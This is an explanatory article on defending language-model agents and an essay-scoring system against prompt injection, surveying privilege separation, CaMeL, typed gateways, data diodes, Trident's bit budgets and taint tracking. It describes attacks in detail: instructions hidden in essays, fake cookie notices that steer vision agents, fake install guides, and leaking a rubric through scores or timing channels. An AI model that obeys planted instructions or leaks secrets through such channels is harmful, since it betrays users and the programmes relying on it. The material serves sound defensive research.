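Programs can make exceptions with an "endorse" command. In one example, a model reads an untrusted email in a forked and cleared conversation and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. The program then endorses the category so that it can appear in the subject line of a reply. If there are n categories, someone who controls the email can pass on at most log₂ n bits. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot be used to leak secrets. Limiting the number of possible values protects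 a scorer less. A score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values and so carries at most about 6.7 bits, but an applicant who plants an instruction in her essay only needs the score to be 100.

All the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorems describe the same program that calls the model, so programmers don't have to write a separate version that could contain mistakes. Only the network request is unverified.

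Garby and colleagues then tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. The agent writes its plan as code before it sees any outside data. They tried nine attacks on each of 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, with three models and three repetitions. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

The labels explain only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never contain, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. The labels were really tested only in the other 47, which included both failures. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had endorsed the file, as the task required. Without endorsement,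 both the attack and the user's request would fail. An instruction planted in an essay poses the same problem.

The protection made the LLMbda agent only slightly less useful. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, the agent completed 36 of 48 task runs. CaMeL, an earlier defence of similar design, completed 32 with its security policies off and 18 with them on. Endorsement explains part of the gap, since the LLMbda agent completed five or six fewer runs on the two models tested without it.

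### Testing a system by replay

Most deployed systems have no such proof, but their developers can test for non-interference with a replay test, which runs the complete system twice with the same essay and rubric but a different chat each time. The chat goes to the assistant, as in normal use, and not directly to the scorer. The test should use the same memory settings, shared storage and retry rules as the real system, because any of these might carry information from the chat to the scorer. When the runs are repeated, alternating between the two chats helps prevent a change in the model partway through from being mistaken for an effect of the chat.

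Because scores vary at random, each chat needs many runs. Let σ be the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same essay, and δ the smallest shift worth detecting. The usual approximation for the number of scores per chat is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the chat has no effect, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a true shift of size δ four times in five. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a shift of 1 point, n is about 392 for each chat, or 784 scores in total for one essay and one pair of chats. Detecting a shift of half a point takes four times as many scores.

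Putting an instruction to award zero points in one of the chats can reduce the number of scores the test needs. If the scorer receives and obeys the instruction, the score might shift by 20 points or more. By the same formula, about one score per chat would then be enough, although a careful tester would collect a few more. This method detects only leaks of the chat text itself, and only if the model obeys the instruction.

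In the reverse test, the tester keeps the applicant's questions the same and changes the rubric. A person or a program then guesses from the assistant's replies which rubric was in place. With two equally likely rubrics, the best possible guesser is right with probability ½ + ½D, where D is the statistical distance between the distributions of replies under the two rubrics. If guesses are reliably right more than half the time, the replies leak information about the rubric. If they are right only about half the time, there may still be a leak that the guesser failed to detect.

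A replay test can find no difference even when information flows. With 392 scores per chat, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the averages is about 0.7 points, so a smaller shift could easily go unnoticed. The spread could also change while the averages stay equal, as in the example with the cut-off at 62.

The larger difficulty is that non-interference covers every possible chat, and a test covers only a few. Suppose the software forwards a chat to the scorer only if it contains a certain rare word, which appears in one chat in a thousand. A test with 392 randomly chosen chats would have a 68% chance of never including that word. Even if the word appeared once and changed the score by 40 points, the average would move by only a tenth of a point. Ahmadian and Torfah face the same problem in testing systems whose workings they cannot see. Sampling gives firm limits on the error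 in an average, but estimating the worst case over all inputs requires extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

A developer who can see inside the system can check the scorer's context directly by comparing the requests sent to the scorer in two replays, since each request contains everything the model will read. If the requests match byte for byte, the context cannot carry any difference between those two chats, and no statistics are necessary. Inspecting the code that assembles the requests can extend this conclusion to untested chats. Repeated scores are still useful for finding effects that do not pass through the request, such as a retry that happens only after certain chats.

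## How does privilege separation divide work between model instances?

A scorer has to read essays that may contain planted instructions, so its designers can't cut it off from all untrusted text. They can instead assume that the scorer might follow those instructions, and restrict what it can do so that the harm is limited. Programmers used this approach, called privilege separation, in ordinary software long before anyone applied it to language models.

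### Least privilege and OpenSSH

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. The paper also lists a different principle with a confusingly similar name, separation of privilege, which requires two keys for one action, as with a bank's safe-deposit box.

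Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied least privilege to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Before that, the process handling each connection held superuser rights, which give full control of the machine, throughout the connection. A stranger who found one exploitable bug in that process's code could take over the machine without a password.

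Provos and colleagues split this process in two. An unprivileged process, the child, handles all the network traffic. Until the user logs in, it has no special rights and can access only an empty directory. A privileged process, the monitor, checks passwords and does the few other things that need special rights, but only when the child requests them. The monitor accepts a short list of requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and shuts down if the child sends any other. The child never receives the server's private key. It sends the monitor the data to sign and gets back a signature.

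An attacker who takes over the child can still open network connections from the machine and exploit any trust that other programs place in its address. She can also use up processing time, or send the monitor malformed requests in the hope of finding a flaw there too. Once a user has logged in, the attacker has all of that user's rights, but she gets superuser rights only if the monitor or the operating system also has a flaw.

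After the split, about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. If mistakes are spread evenly through the code, about two thirds of future mistakes would no longer give an attacker control of the machine. The split also limited the damage from a serious flaw in the login code that Provos and colleagues did not know about when they built the split. Logins and file transfers took less than 1% longer.

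### From processes to model instances

A typical language-model agent resembles OpenSSH before privilege separation. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) points out that such an agent can call any of its tools at any time, even when an attacker's text is steering it. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as data that the processor must never run as code. A language model has no equivalent, because anything in its context can affect what it does next. An attacker can therefore steer the agent by finding wording that works, without having to find a programming mistake.

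The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, proposed a split for this situation. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes a privileged model that takes the user's requests and can use tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes material between them. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the system works as follows:

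1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email under the name $VAR1. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
4. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
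5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model has handled the email and the summary without reading either. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot delete anything. The quarantined model has less power than OpenSSH's unprivileged child process, which can make requests to its privileged parent.

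Willison lets the controller show the quarantined model's output to the privileged model in one case, when the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the answer is one of them. He calls his own solution "pretty bad". The design makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the privileged model undoes the protection. It also relies on the user not to paste an attacker's text into a request.

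*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs, including the dual-LLM pattern. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Affect the choice, if it is in the user's own message |
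| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate instance reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and a final step combines the answers | Change the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted values by name only | Change those values |
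| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program, which can call quarantined instances | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Affect whatever happens before the removal |

Every pattern makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with the current kind of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications, where designers can rule out most actions in advance.

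### CaMeL's plan, interpreter and policies

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in the dual-LLM pattern and designed CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will pass it on without being able to read it. The assistant then sends the document as the user asked, but to the wrong person.

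In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the notes. The program calls tools to fetch the notes and send the email. When a step requires interpreting text, the program calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer to return, such as an email address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from. Since the address came from the notes, it is as untrusted as they are. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might let the program read email freely but send it only to recipients the user trusts. If the address in the notes is not trusted, CaMeL can ask the user before it sends anything.

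The arrangement can also protect privacy. The privileged model never sees the user's documents, so the company that runs it doesn't either. A smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The arrangement also has drawbacks, because somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving everything.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that planning in advance requires the privileged model to write code that processes a tool's output without having seen any, so developers have to describe each tool's output format beforehand. They can do this once for each set of tools. *Twin Agent* (2026) raises the harder problem that the plan cannot directly use anything the agent discovers along the way. A programming agent has to read error messages and change its approach repeatedly, so a fixed plan suits it badly.

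### What the policy checks cost

Researchers have rerun CaMeL with and without its policy checks on AgentDojo, the set of prompt-injection tests that Garby and colleagues used for their own agent. The table shows how many tasks CaMeL completed without any attacks. The banking figures come from Garby and colleagues, who ran each task three times. The figures for Slack, a workplace messaging service, come from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

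| Tasks | Model | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

The checks roughly halve the number of completed banking tasks and cut the number of completed Slack tasks by more than half. Many of the tasks require untrusted data to determine a sensitive action, as when the LLMbda agent had to endorse a file before it could make a payment. The losses do not seem to come from weak models or from something specific to CaMeL. *Language-Based Agent Control* introduces a different system, which completed between 14 and 18 Slack tasks with its policies off and between 8 and 10 with them on.

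In return, the checks stopped the few attacks that the split had let through. In the completed runs that Garby and colleagues report, totalled across the two models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them. These figures probably understate the value of the checks, which looks too small here to justify their drawbacks. As in the tests of the LLMbda agent, most of the attacks needed an action outside the plan, so they barely tested the checks. An attacker who knew the plan would target the values inside it.

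*SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the model see each result before choosing its next step, completed 59, but a small share of attacks succeeded.

An agent can also do without the split. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a single agent whose code must pass strict checks on where data may go. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL and blocked every injection except one, in which it quoted a hotel review that contained the attacker's recommendation. But a planted instruction can change what an agent without a split tries to do, so its security depends entirely on the checks. A split makes many attacks fail even if the checks have gaps, as CaMeL's do.

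### False data in an approved plan

The split fixes which actions an agent may take, but not the data those actions use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked example. A plan reads a user's private notes and an email from an attacker, passes both to the quarantined model to draft a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. An instruction in the email makes the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply. The attacker gets the notes even though the quarantined model called no tools and the plan ran exactly as written. Giving the quarantined model only the email would have prevented this, so least privilege has to cover what a model can read as well as what it can do.

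Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from data injection, in which the attacker gives no instructions but supplies false information that the agent acts on while trying to help. In their example, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide, which leads it to install malicious software. The guide contains no instruction to disobey the user, so a model trained to ignore planted instructions might still follow it.

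A plan fixed in advance can still permit almost any action. In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's privileged model had written a program with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents determined which tools were used. With the policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, as they could have without the split.

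Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a less extreme version of this, which they call branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model cannot see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for whatever might appear there. For example, the program closes a cookie notice if one covers the page, and opens the browser if it isn't open. While the program runs, a quarantined vision model reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks.

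A false report at any of these branches can make the program take the wrong one. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program used the vision model to find the cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake one, and the click took the agent to the attacker's website. The attacker did not need to know much about the user's task, because web-browsing plans routinely handle cookie notices.

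CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried two other defences. Comparing the vision model's answer with the page's code exposed the fake notice in simple banners, which the code identifies as advertisements, but not in more elaborate ones. Asking a second vision model to confirm the answer did not reliably separate fake notices from real ones without also rejecting many harmless pages. In a further attack, small changes to a banner's pixels deceived both models.

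The split still limits what an attacker can do. She cannot make the agent email a password if the program contains no step that sends email, and an attack that needs several false reports in the right order is harder than one that needs a single click. But the split also makes the agent complete fewer tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the split, the protected system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, though a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

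### Privileges in the scholarship system

The scholarship programme can avoid most of these drawbacks because it doesn't need a model to plan anything. The steps are the same for every applicant, and no essay can add to them. Ordinary software can send the rubric and one essay to the scorer, receive a number, and record it.

The scorer is then a quarantined model. It should have no tools, no access to the web or the score database, and no way to message applicants. The software should check that the reply is a whole number from 0 to 100 and save it under the applicant whose essay it just sent. If the scorer named the applicant, an instruction hidden in an essay could make it record a low score for someone else. Restricting the reply to a number also limits how much of the rubric an injected instruction could reveal.

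The assistant talks to applicants, so it needs limits too. It can use public documents to answer questions, but a deadline extension should work like a request to OpenSSH's monitor. The assistant submits the request, and ordinary software checks that it concerns the logged-in applicant and that the rules allow an extension.

| Part | What it reads | What it can do | Harm if an attacker controls it |
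|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | One applicant's messages and public documents | Reply, or request an extension | Misleading replies or an undeserved extension |
| Scorer | The rubric and one essay | Return a number | A wrong score for that essay |
| Ordinary software | Essays, requests and scores | Record scores and change deadlines | Any score or deadline could be wrong |

The last row shows why programmers should keep the software small and check it carefully. As with OpenSSH, the split concentrates the serious risk in the part that strangers cannot easily influence.

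Each essay also needs a fresh instance of the scorer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar system that ranks job applicants by their CVs. If one model reads all the CVs together, an instruction hidden in one can make it ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. They recommend the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate instance scores each CV and ordinary software picks the highest scores. A planted instruction can then raise the score of its own CV but cannot change the scores of the others.

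Beurer-Kellner and colleagues seem fairly unconcerned about the remaining problem, noting that an applicant could also move up the ranking by sending a particularly good-looking CV. That offers little reassurance to a scholarship programme, which wants to reward good essays, not planted instructions. If there are ten awards, an applicant who cheats her way into the top ten pushes out an honest applicant, even though nobody has altered the honest applicant's score.

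Privilege separation therefore protects a scorer less well than it protects an email assistant. An email assistant's worst failures are usually actions, such as deleting files or sending private documents to a stranger, and the split can prevent many of them. A dishonest applicant only wants a higher score, and taking away the scorer's tools doesn't make the score any more accurate.

Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle offers some help. Before making an award, the programme could require both a high score and approval from a person who has read the essay. A second model would be a weaker check, because it would read the same planted instruction and might follow it too. With ten awards, a committee member could read every winning essay in an afternoon and would probably notice an instruction to give full marks, if the software shows her the same text it sent to the scorer. Applicants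 can hide instructions in tiny or white type, so she should read the extracted text and not only the formatted page.

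## What may cross a one-way gateway between two instances?

In the scholarship system, ordinary software carries each essay to the scorer and brings a number back. This software is a gateway, the component that decides what may pass between two instances and in which direction. Engineers built gateways for secret military networks long before language models existed. They struggled mainly to confirm that a message had arrived without creating a way for secrets to leak out.

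### Data diodes and acknowledgements

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving side has no transmitter, so no mistake in its software can send data back. A power station can use a diode to let outsiders read measurements from its control network without letting them send commands to it. A military can install one in the opposite direction, so that reports enter its secret network and nothing leaves.

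The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. On an ordinary network, the receiver returns an acknowledgement, and the sender tries again if none comes. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) examines what happens when a low-security system, Low, passes messages to a high-security system, High, without acknowledgements. If Low writes into High's memory, it cannot detect an error and resend the message. If High instead reads from Low's memory, Low has to estimate when each message is safe to delete, and it may keep deleting unread messages after High has crashed.

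Acknowledgements solve this problem but create another, because High controls when they are sent. Hostile software inside High can acknowledge a message after time t to signal a 0, and after 2t to signal a 1. An accomplice inside Low can then read the secret from the delays, even though every acknowledgement is identical. Equal numbers of zeros and ones would carry 0.67 bits per interval t, and using the quicker signal more often raises this to at most 0.69. If t is a millisecond, the channel can leak up to almost 700 bits per second.

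### How the Pump limits the return channel

Kang and Moskowitz worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, where they designed a gateway called the Pump. It contains a buffer with room for n messages and works as follows:

1. Low sends a message, and the Pump stores it in the buffer.
2. The Pump itself acknowledges the message to Low, after a random delay.
3. The Pump passes the message to High and deletes its copy when High acknowledges it.

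The Pump can accept a message without waiting for High while the buffer has space. Once the buffer is full, the Pump must wait for High to take a message before accepting another, so hostile software in High can signal clearly only by letting the buffer fill.

The Pump makes this slow and unreliable. It keeps a moving average of High's recent acknowledgement times and adjusts the random delay so that Low receives acknowledgements at about the same average rate. The buffer then rarely fills, and honest users lose almost no speed, since messages can't move faster than High accepts them. If hostile software slows High down to fill the buffer, the average rises and every later signal takes longer. The delays follow an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If they had one, High could send an unmistakable signal by exceeding it.

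Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a Pump with a buffer of n messages cuts the worst-case capacity of the return channel to less than 1/n of its former value. A buffer of 100 messages would reduce 1,000 bits a second to 10. Part of their argument is informal, because they estimated the effect of signalling through the moving average without a full analysis. Ten bits a second is still enough to send a 600-letter rubric in about five minutes, at five bits a letter. The Pump nevertheless became a standard defence against such channels, according to *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*.

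The scholarship programme has an easier problem. Its web server can save each essay to disk and confirm receipt without waiting for the scorer. This buffer never fills, because a disk has room for every essay the programme will ever receive.

### Read-only access and one-way links

Giving the scoring software read-only access to the assistant's database still lets information flow both ways. The software can't change records, but it has to send requests to read them. If the database logs those requests, anyone on the assistant's side who can read the log can see when the scoring software has requested the same record twice. An administrator can also change the read-only setting, or a bug can bypass it, whereas a fibre link with no transmitter at the receiving end has no such setting.

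A diode controls which way data flows but not what the data contains, so an instruction planted in an essay crosses with the essay. A diode also can't sit between the scoring software and a model that a company hosts, because the software has to send a request and receive a reply. It could sit between the web server and the whole scoring side, but the scorer would still read whatever the applicant wrote. To limit what a message can do on arrival, the gateway has to restrict the message's form.

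### Messages with no room for an instruction

The dual-LLM pattern hides untrusted text from the privileged model, so it cannot handle tasks where that text should affect the choice of action. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can answer the privileged model only with integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the designer has vetted. One message can combine several of these values but cannot contain free text.

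Their first test is a shopping agent that reads customer reviews, in which an attacker might plant an instruction. The quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. Ordinary software can then compute the median of each score. The privileged model sees the medians, the number of reviews and the rest of the product page.

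Suppose five reviews earn support scores of 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. An attacker adds an instruction to one of the reviews that scored 9, and the quarantined model obeys it as far as it can by returning 0. The scores become 0, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and the median is still 8. An attacker who wrote three of the five reviews could set the median to anything from 0 to 10, but could not tell the agent to leave the page.

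The second agent schedules meetings by email. The model that can see the user's calendar receives only a list of suggested time slots. The third agent fixes software bugs. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the files and line numbers to examine.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed values | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, typed values |
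|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Using typed values did not reduce the performance of the shopping and calendar agents, since a rating or a time slot contains nearly everything they need. The bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often, because a bug report often explains what the program should have done, and a list of line numbers can't convey that.

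The bug-fixing agent recovers some of the lost information in a way that other designers could copy. A planning model that never sees the bug report writes three repair plans from the typed values. A quarantined judge, which has the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The judge can use everything in the report, but an attacker who controls it can at most choose the worst of the three plans.

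### Firewalls in both directions

A guided arrangement needs a gateway in each direction. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) presents a pair of gateways built for an assistant that deals with another company's agent, for example to book a trip. The other agent may try to manipulate the assistant or coax private information out of it.

A model converts each incoming message into fields such as room type and price per night. Ordinary software then deletes any field or value that the format does not allow. Names can't come from a fixed list, so the software replaces them with labels. If a hotel's name is actually an order to the assistant, the assistant receives only a label such as "hotel_3". An attacker might manipulate the converting model, but the software still checks its output.

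On the outgoing side, another model limits what the assistant receives by making the user's data less specific. For example, it might replace a home address with "the Paris area". This model receives neither the other agent's messages nor the assistant's query, so the other agent cannot influence it.

On the travel tasks with GPT-5, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5% to 7.8%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant from 55.3% to 3.3%. The quality of the travel plans did not fall. The incoming firewall alone cut successful manipulation to 1.1%, which is within the margin of error of the 3.3% for both firewalls together. Making data less specific also protected privacy much better than only choosing whether to share or withhold each item. In a comparison on half of the user profiles, privacy attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time with that simpler filter and 5.5%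 with the two firewalls.

### Counting the bits

A message that could have taken N forms has a capacity of log₂ N bits, as with the fixed categories in LLMbda. The table compares several formats. A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word.

| Message | Possible messages | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 |
| Two ratings from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.92 |
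| Ten ratings with three levels each | 59,049 | 15.8 |
| Twenty free tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| Integer of up to 100 digits | 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |

The last two rows are equal because each token carries as much information as five decimal digits. A gateway that accepts "an integer" without limiting its size therefore lets through as much information as one that accepts a sentence. The receiving model would have to decode the number to follow any instruction inside it, and it would not normally decode it. Even so, specifying a range such as 0 to 10 is easy and removes the possibility.

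With each additional message, the number of possible combinations multiplies, so the capacities in bits add. Two scores have 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations and can carry 13.3 bits. Fifty scores can carry about 333 bits, slightly more than the twenty free tokens. A hidden examiner that signals only "probe further" or "move on" after each of thirty answers can send 30 bits. A missing field also counts as a possible value, and the length of a list adds capacity if the sender can choose it.

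These figures are upper limits. An applicant would learn much less about the rubric from honest scores, but a planted instruction could use more of the capacity. Suppose an essay contains an instruction to return the rubric's first letter as a number, with A as 1. A reply of 20 would mean T, and it would pass the software's check for a whole number from 0 to 100. An applicant who could resubmit and see every score could recover the rubric one letter at a time. If she can submit only once and learns only whether she won, she gets at most one bit.

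### Short hints in free text

Typed values require a designer to predict what information the privileged model will need. *Twin Agent* avoids this by allowing short free-text messages. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material and sends hints to a "Safe Agent", which carries out the actions. The Explore Agent can also see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it only needs to supply what is missing for the next step.

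Hints for fixing software could be at most 100 characters long. With the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard, one hint can carry up to 657 bits, nearly a hundred times as much as a score. On 232 software faults, GPT-5.2 repaired 61.2% without protection, and 97% of planted instructions succeeded. With hints, it repaired 62.5%, and none of the same instructions succeeded. With no communication between the two agents, it repaired none of the faults. Jacob and colleagues' typed version repaired 45.0% of a similar set with the same model, so free text seems to help considerably here.

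The design's security depends on the assumption that strong models rarely obey very short injections, and on a detector that blocks suspicious hints. An attack built to exploit the design sometimes succeeded. The attackers used a model to search for persuasive hints, then planted text in the bug report that told the Explore Agent to copy one out. In a separate test, the Explore Agent always complied. In the full system, the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). It resisted in all 55 reruns of those 11 cases, which suggests that the successes were partly luck, but an attacker who can try many times needs only one success. Longer hints helped the agent repair more faults but also made attacks more likely to succeed.

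### Trident's budgets

A limit on each message doesn't limit the total. *Trident* (2026) describes an agent with a budget, in bits, for everything that untrusted text may tell it during a task. The agent has three models:

- The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text.
- The data model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools.
- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and other trusted information, before any model reads the untrusted data.

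A reference monitor, which is ordinary software, checks every output of all three models before it takes effect.

Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with a caterer's email and pay the invoice. The planner sends two queries. The answer to whether the email contains an invoice carries one bit, and the answer to which of three approved suppliers sent it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The amount adds no bits because the monitor keeps it sealed and gives the planner only a name for it, much as Willison's controller does. The rules cap the payment and require the account number to come from the company's supplier records, so the monitor rejects any new bank details an attacker has added to the email.

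Each such answer uses part of the influence budget, β. The amount depends on how many answers were possible, regardless of which one is returned. If hidden data could affect whether a step succeeds or fails, learning the result uses one bit of a separate feedback budget, σ. The monitor refuses any step that would exceed the remaining budget.

A trace is the record of everything the planner proposes and learns and every action the agent takes, without the sealed contents. Suppose that the user's request, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, and only the attacker's text varies. The attacker can then produce at most this many traces:

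2^(β + σ)

For example, let β = 6 and σ = 2. The planner could use its six bits of influence for a yes-or-no question (one bit), a choice from eight categories (three bits) and a count from 0 to 3 (two bits). It could also receive a success-or-failure result for each of two steps. That gives 2 × 8 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 256 combinations, or 2⁸. Whatever the email contains, the attacker can only choose among 256 traces. If both budgets are zero, only one trace is possible, so the attacker's text cannot interfere with the plan. A Lean proof establishes this limit for a formal model of the monitor.

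In nearly all of the 45 test tasks, part of the plan depended on untrusted text. Under attack, Trident's completion rate ranged from 54.2% with GPT-4.1 to 74.2% with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 20.2% to 68.1% for unprotected agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident completed 64.4% of tasks, while a rival system that asked the user for approval more often completed 75.2%. At most 4.8% of attacks on Trident succeeded if the user approved every request, and none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

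In these tests, the researchers set the budgets so high that they never ran out, so the measured security came from the sealed text, the rules and the user's approval. The median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 of feedback, depending on the model, so budgets of 6 and 2 bits would have stopped a typical run. Even 19 and 5 bits allow 2²⁴ traces, or almost 17 million. Capping each budget at 32 bits would allow 2⁶⁴ traces. The researchers estimated that with GPT-4.1, this cap would reduce the share of tasks completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%, and successful attacks from 4.1% to 3.1%. The budgets would give a stronger guarantee on short tasks that need only a few answers.

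### False values and one-bit secrets

A small integer or a choice from a fixed list can still be false, even though it cannot carry a new instruction. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could mislead the quarantined model into returning irrelevant or deceptive values. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, about three quarters of the manipulations that still succeeded involved valid but self-serving offers, such as insurance the user did not need. Removing sales talk can even make a false offer harder to spot, because pushy language might have aroused suspicion.

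A count of traces also does not measure how harmful each one is. One of the 256 might include a payment to the wrong supplier, and a single false answer could select it, as in the branch steering Foerster and colleagues demonstrated. A designer can reduce the danger by taking important values from trusted records, as Trident does with account numbers, or by checking them against an outside source. Such a check should reject a five-star hotel in central Paris listed at €30 a night. No trusted record contains the correct score for an essay, so the scholarship software cannot distinguish a genuine 100 from one that an injection produced.

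A hidden channel's capacity is also not enough by itself to show how dangerous the channel is, as Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels*. Copying a rubric takes thousands of bits, but revealing whether an applicant has won takes only one. Trident's budgets do not count such leaks, since they measure how far untrusted text influences the agent, not what the agent reveals. For instance, if the agent accepts a meeting, the other person learns that the user is free at that time.

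Suppose a programmer adds one field to the gateway between the scholarship assistant and the scorer, "applicant mentioned hardship: yes or no". This field gives the scorer exactly the fact that the programme wanted to keep from it, even though the message is as small as possible, may be accurate, and leaves no room for an applicant to hide an instruction.

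## Can labels follow information through a language model?

The hardship field gets through because this kind of gateway checks only a message's format, and a yes or no looks the same whether it came from the web form or from a private chat. Taint tracking records where data came from. Software labels each piece of data where it enters the system (a source), copies the label to anything computed from that data, and checks the label before the data reaches a place where it could do harm (a sink). In the scholarship system, the help-desk chat is a source and the scorer's input is a sink.

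### Combining labels

Label systems for agents build on a model that Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Her labels form a lattice, an ordering by strictness in which any two labels have a join. The join is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data computed from two sources gets the join of their labels and may flow only to a place whose label is at least as strict.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses lists of permitted readers as secrecy labels. The join of two lists contains only the readers on both. Suppose the scholarship programme labels the chat private, so only the help desk may read it, while the help desk, the scorer and the committee may all read the web form.

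1. The applicant mentions the hospital in the chat, and the software stores her message with the private label.
2. A model writes a case summary from the chat and the form. Only the help desk is on both lists, so the summary is private too.
3. A programmer's new script collects everything filed under her applicant number and tries to send it to the scorer. The scorer is not on the summary's list, so the check refuses.

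The check compares two lists and doesn't examine the summary's text, so it would reject a summary that said only "circumstances noted" or gave only the date she applied. It would reject the hardship field for the same reason.

### Explicit and implicit flows

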